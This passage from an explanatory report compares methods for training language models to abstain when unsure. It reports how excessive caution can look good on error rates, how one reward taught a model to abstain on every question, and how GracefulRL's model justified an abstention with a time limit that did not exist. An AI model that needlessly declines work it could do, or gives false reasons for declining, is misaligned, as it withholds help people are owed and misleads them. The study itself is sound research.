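Arora and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths problems, using five values of c at once. Each problem ended with a sentence specifying how cautious the model should be. At c = 0, the instruction was to attempt an answer even if unsure, and at c = 0.8 it was to be "quite careful and avoid guessing". The training data did not mark any problem as too hard.

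They tested the larger model on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students. Its error rate was 8.9% with the most cautious prompt and 79.1% with the boldest. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the cautious prompt.

Given the error rate under the bold prompt, at most 20.9% of attempts were correct, so at most 17.8% were correct under the cautious prompt. If the true figures are close to these maximums, the model kept 85% of its correct answers and only 11% of its wrong ones. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, its decisions about whether to answer had an AUROC of about 0.87. As in the forecasting experiments, some of this performance probably reflects which problems are hard in general. A refund agent with this record would hand over about one in seven of the claims it could have settled.

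Whether the cautious prompt is worth using depends on the value of an abstention. Per 100 problems, the prompt gave about 18 correct answers, 9 errors and 73 abstentions. If each abstention is worth 0.8 of a correct answer, as in training, this scores about 76 points, but abstaining on every problem would score 80. At that value, the model should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being correct, and at most two thirds of its answers were correct. The cautious prompt beats both always answering and always abstaining if an abstention is worth between about 0.04 and 0.67 of a correct answer.

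GracefulRL also achieved more successes with fewer errors than RLCR with a threshold. The two methods differ in how they train models to answer as well as how they train them to be cautious, so the comparison doesn't show that learning when to abstain works better than learning to state confidence. Arora and colleagues suggest that a different training method might let RLCR preserve more accuracy.

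In Minesweeper, caution even increased success. A model with 4 billion parameters had to uncover every safe square on a small board within 12 turns. Uncovering a mine counted as an error, and running out of turns without hitting one counted as a fallback. With no reward for falling back, the model won 67.4% of games and lost 17.0% through errors. With c at 0.5, it won 77.4% and lost 6.0% through errors. Training with RLOO and the same reward collapsed, and the model never won.

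Without the fallback reward, errors became much more frequent late in the game, when only a risky move could still earn anything. Arora and colleagues suggest that cautious play also kept the model in positions where it could still win, much as the agent that looks for a window seat before cancelling the flight keeps a safe way out. However, success did not rise steadily with caution. It was 66.0% with c at 0.25 and 73.6% with c at 0.75.

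### Whether abstention needs training

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate program that withholds the model's least certain answers. To compare this approach with training, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the program's threshold until it answered the same share of questions as each trained model, since a method could otherwise reduce its errors just by withholding more answers at random. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

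The table shows the share of answers that were wrong, averaged over the nine combinations. The program in the second column samples several answers and measures how closely they agree in meaning. The method in the third column adds ordinary training for correct answers and uses a probe to decide which answers to withhold. UCPO is a newer reinforcement learning method designed to prevent collapse.

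| Abstention training | Trained model | Untrained model with agreement check | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The untrained models with an agreement check did better than R-Tuning and UCPO but worse than TruthRL. TruthRL's advantage came mainly from teaching the models to answer better and had little to do with abstaining. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the agreement check.

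Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong, and it withholds 40 answers, 34 of them wrong. Of the 60 answers it gives, 16 are wrong, an error rate of 27%. If training also corrects three of those 16, the rate falls to 22%, although the model is no better at recognising its errors. Ordinary training for correct answers can produce the same drop, and an external program can then decide what to withhold.

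TruthRL's models were also hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained them with 0.5, 0 or −0.5 points for an abstention. A model maximising its expected score would answer only when its chance of success was above 75%, 50% or 25% respectively. But the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. The shop can change an external program's threshold in a moment, but the probe needs past answers with known outcomes, and the agreement check needs several answers to each question.

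In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) also compared training with external selection, using Qwen3-14B. A correct answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention earned 0, so the model should answer only if its chance of being correct was above t. They tested four kinds of reinforcement learning, a filter based on the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, and a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that judged each answer.

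They trained and calibrated everything on TriviaQA questions, then tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The table averages the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| Method | TriviaQA: points per 100 questions | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong when answering | NQ-Open: points per 100 questions | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong when answering |
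|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | −14.1 | 79% | 43% | −27.9 | 57% | 74% |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | +0.9 | 28% | 22% | −2.3 | 10% | 49% |
| Calibrated filter | +2.4 | 20% | 23% | −3.1 | 11% | 64% |
| Trained selector | +4.2 | 31% | 15% | −1.2 | 10% | 43% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | none | 0 | 0% | none |

On TriviaQA, the selector did best, and the prompt did much worse than never answering. The reinforcement learning results varied too much between runs to show which variant helped. Those runs used only 504 questions, so longer training might do better. Changing the reward's penalty also has no effect when every sampled response to a question is an answer, because it lowers all the scores equally and training compares the responses only with each other.

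Error rates alone can make excessive caution look good. With a threshold of 0.85, the calibrated filter answered two of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions, both correctly, so its error rate was zero. The selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong, but it scored more points.

### Whether caution carries over to new contexts

An agent trained on its failures with coats may have learned to recognise when it is about to fail, or just which coat claims are difficult. Only the first skill would help with hearing aids. Arora and colleagues tested for this kind of transfer by running their larger model, which had learned to abstain only on maths problems, on *AbstentionBench*. The benchmark covers subjects including history, medicine and moral dilemmas. With more cautious prompts, the model abstained more often on questions it should not have answered. Its average F1 score, which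 combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A similar model with general instruction training scored 0.590.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. About 45% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of about 0.62 on the pooled questions. The comparison is rough because the published score is an average over 20 datasets, but it suggests that much of the rise could come from abstaining more often. The benchmark may also understate the model's judgement, because it counts abstaining on an answerable question as a mistake even when the answer is beyond the model's ability.

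The clearest negative result comes from training on questions about time. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage and a question the passage might not answer, such as who an actor's spouse was in a year when she had none. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on such questions, then tested it on three sets of questions that weren't about time. The table shows how many unanswerable questions it correctly declined.

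| Training | HellaSwag (240 unanswerable) | MMLU (240) | SQuAD (1,531) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 36 | 18 | 1,266 |
| Supervised examples | 43 | 28 | 1,052 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 8 | 11 |

After reinforcement learning, the model almost stopped abstaining on other subjects. Its earlier abstentions had not been very selective, since it had also declined 1,047 answerable SQuAD questions. Supervised training carried over somewhat better, increasing correct abstentions in two of the three collections for this model and in all three for a model with 7 billion parameters.

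The training mixture may explain much of this. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable, and Zhou and colleagues found that the model rarely abstained while training on them. When they raised the share to 50%, it abstained on every question. Apart from points for formatting, a correct abstention earned 1 point and an exact answer earned 2. With half the questions unanswerable, always abstaining earned an average of half a point per question. Always answering earned more only if the model averaged more than 1 point on the answerable questions, which a small model may not manage. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a reward can easily teach a general habit of answering or abstaining than that good judgement can't transfer.

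Both transfer tests mostly used questions that lacked an answer or necessary information, whereas the refund agent has to recognise hearing-aid claims that have an answer it can't find. Trinh and colleagues' training in asking questions has the same limitation. Terven and colleagues' second set of questions is closer to the refund agent's situation, because every question has an established answer that the model may not know.

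Every method scored below zero on those questions, which is worse than always abstaining. The selector still told right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.65 for the model's own estimate. But its probabilities were too high for the new questions. With a threshold of 0.65, only 54% of the answers it accepted were correct. The automatic marking somewhat understated the results because it rejected some correct answers that were worded differently. After the researchers corrected a sample of the marks, the selector's score rose from −1.2 to −0.4 points per 100 questions, and the corrected score is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

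A selector trained on coats might likewise rank hearing-aid claims usefully but let too many through. Until the shop has hearing-aid claims with known outcomes, it could set a much stricter threshold and accept more handovers.

The reasoning that GracefulRL's model writes before abstaining suggests which signals might carry over to other subjects. In a problem about marbles, it calculated that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3. It recognised that this was impossible, failed to find its mistake, and abstained. Such a contradiction is a sign of trouble in any subject. Other explanations are less convincing. In a problem about coins, the model wrote that it could not finish "within the time allowed", although the prompt had set no time limit.

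A refund calculated under last year's consumer code would contain no such contradiction. Training on failures could teach the agent to look up the current code for recent claims, but only if the training included claims affected by a change in the law.
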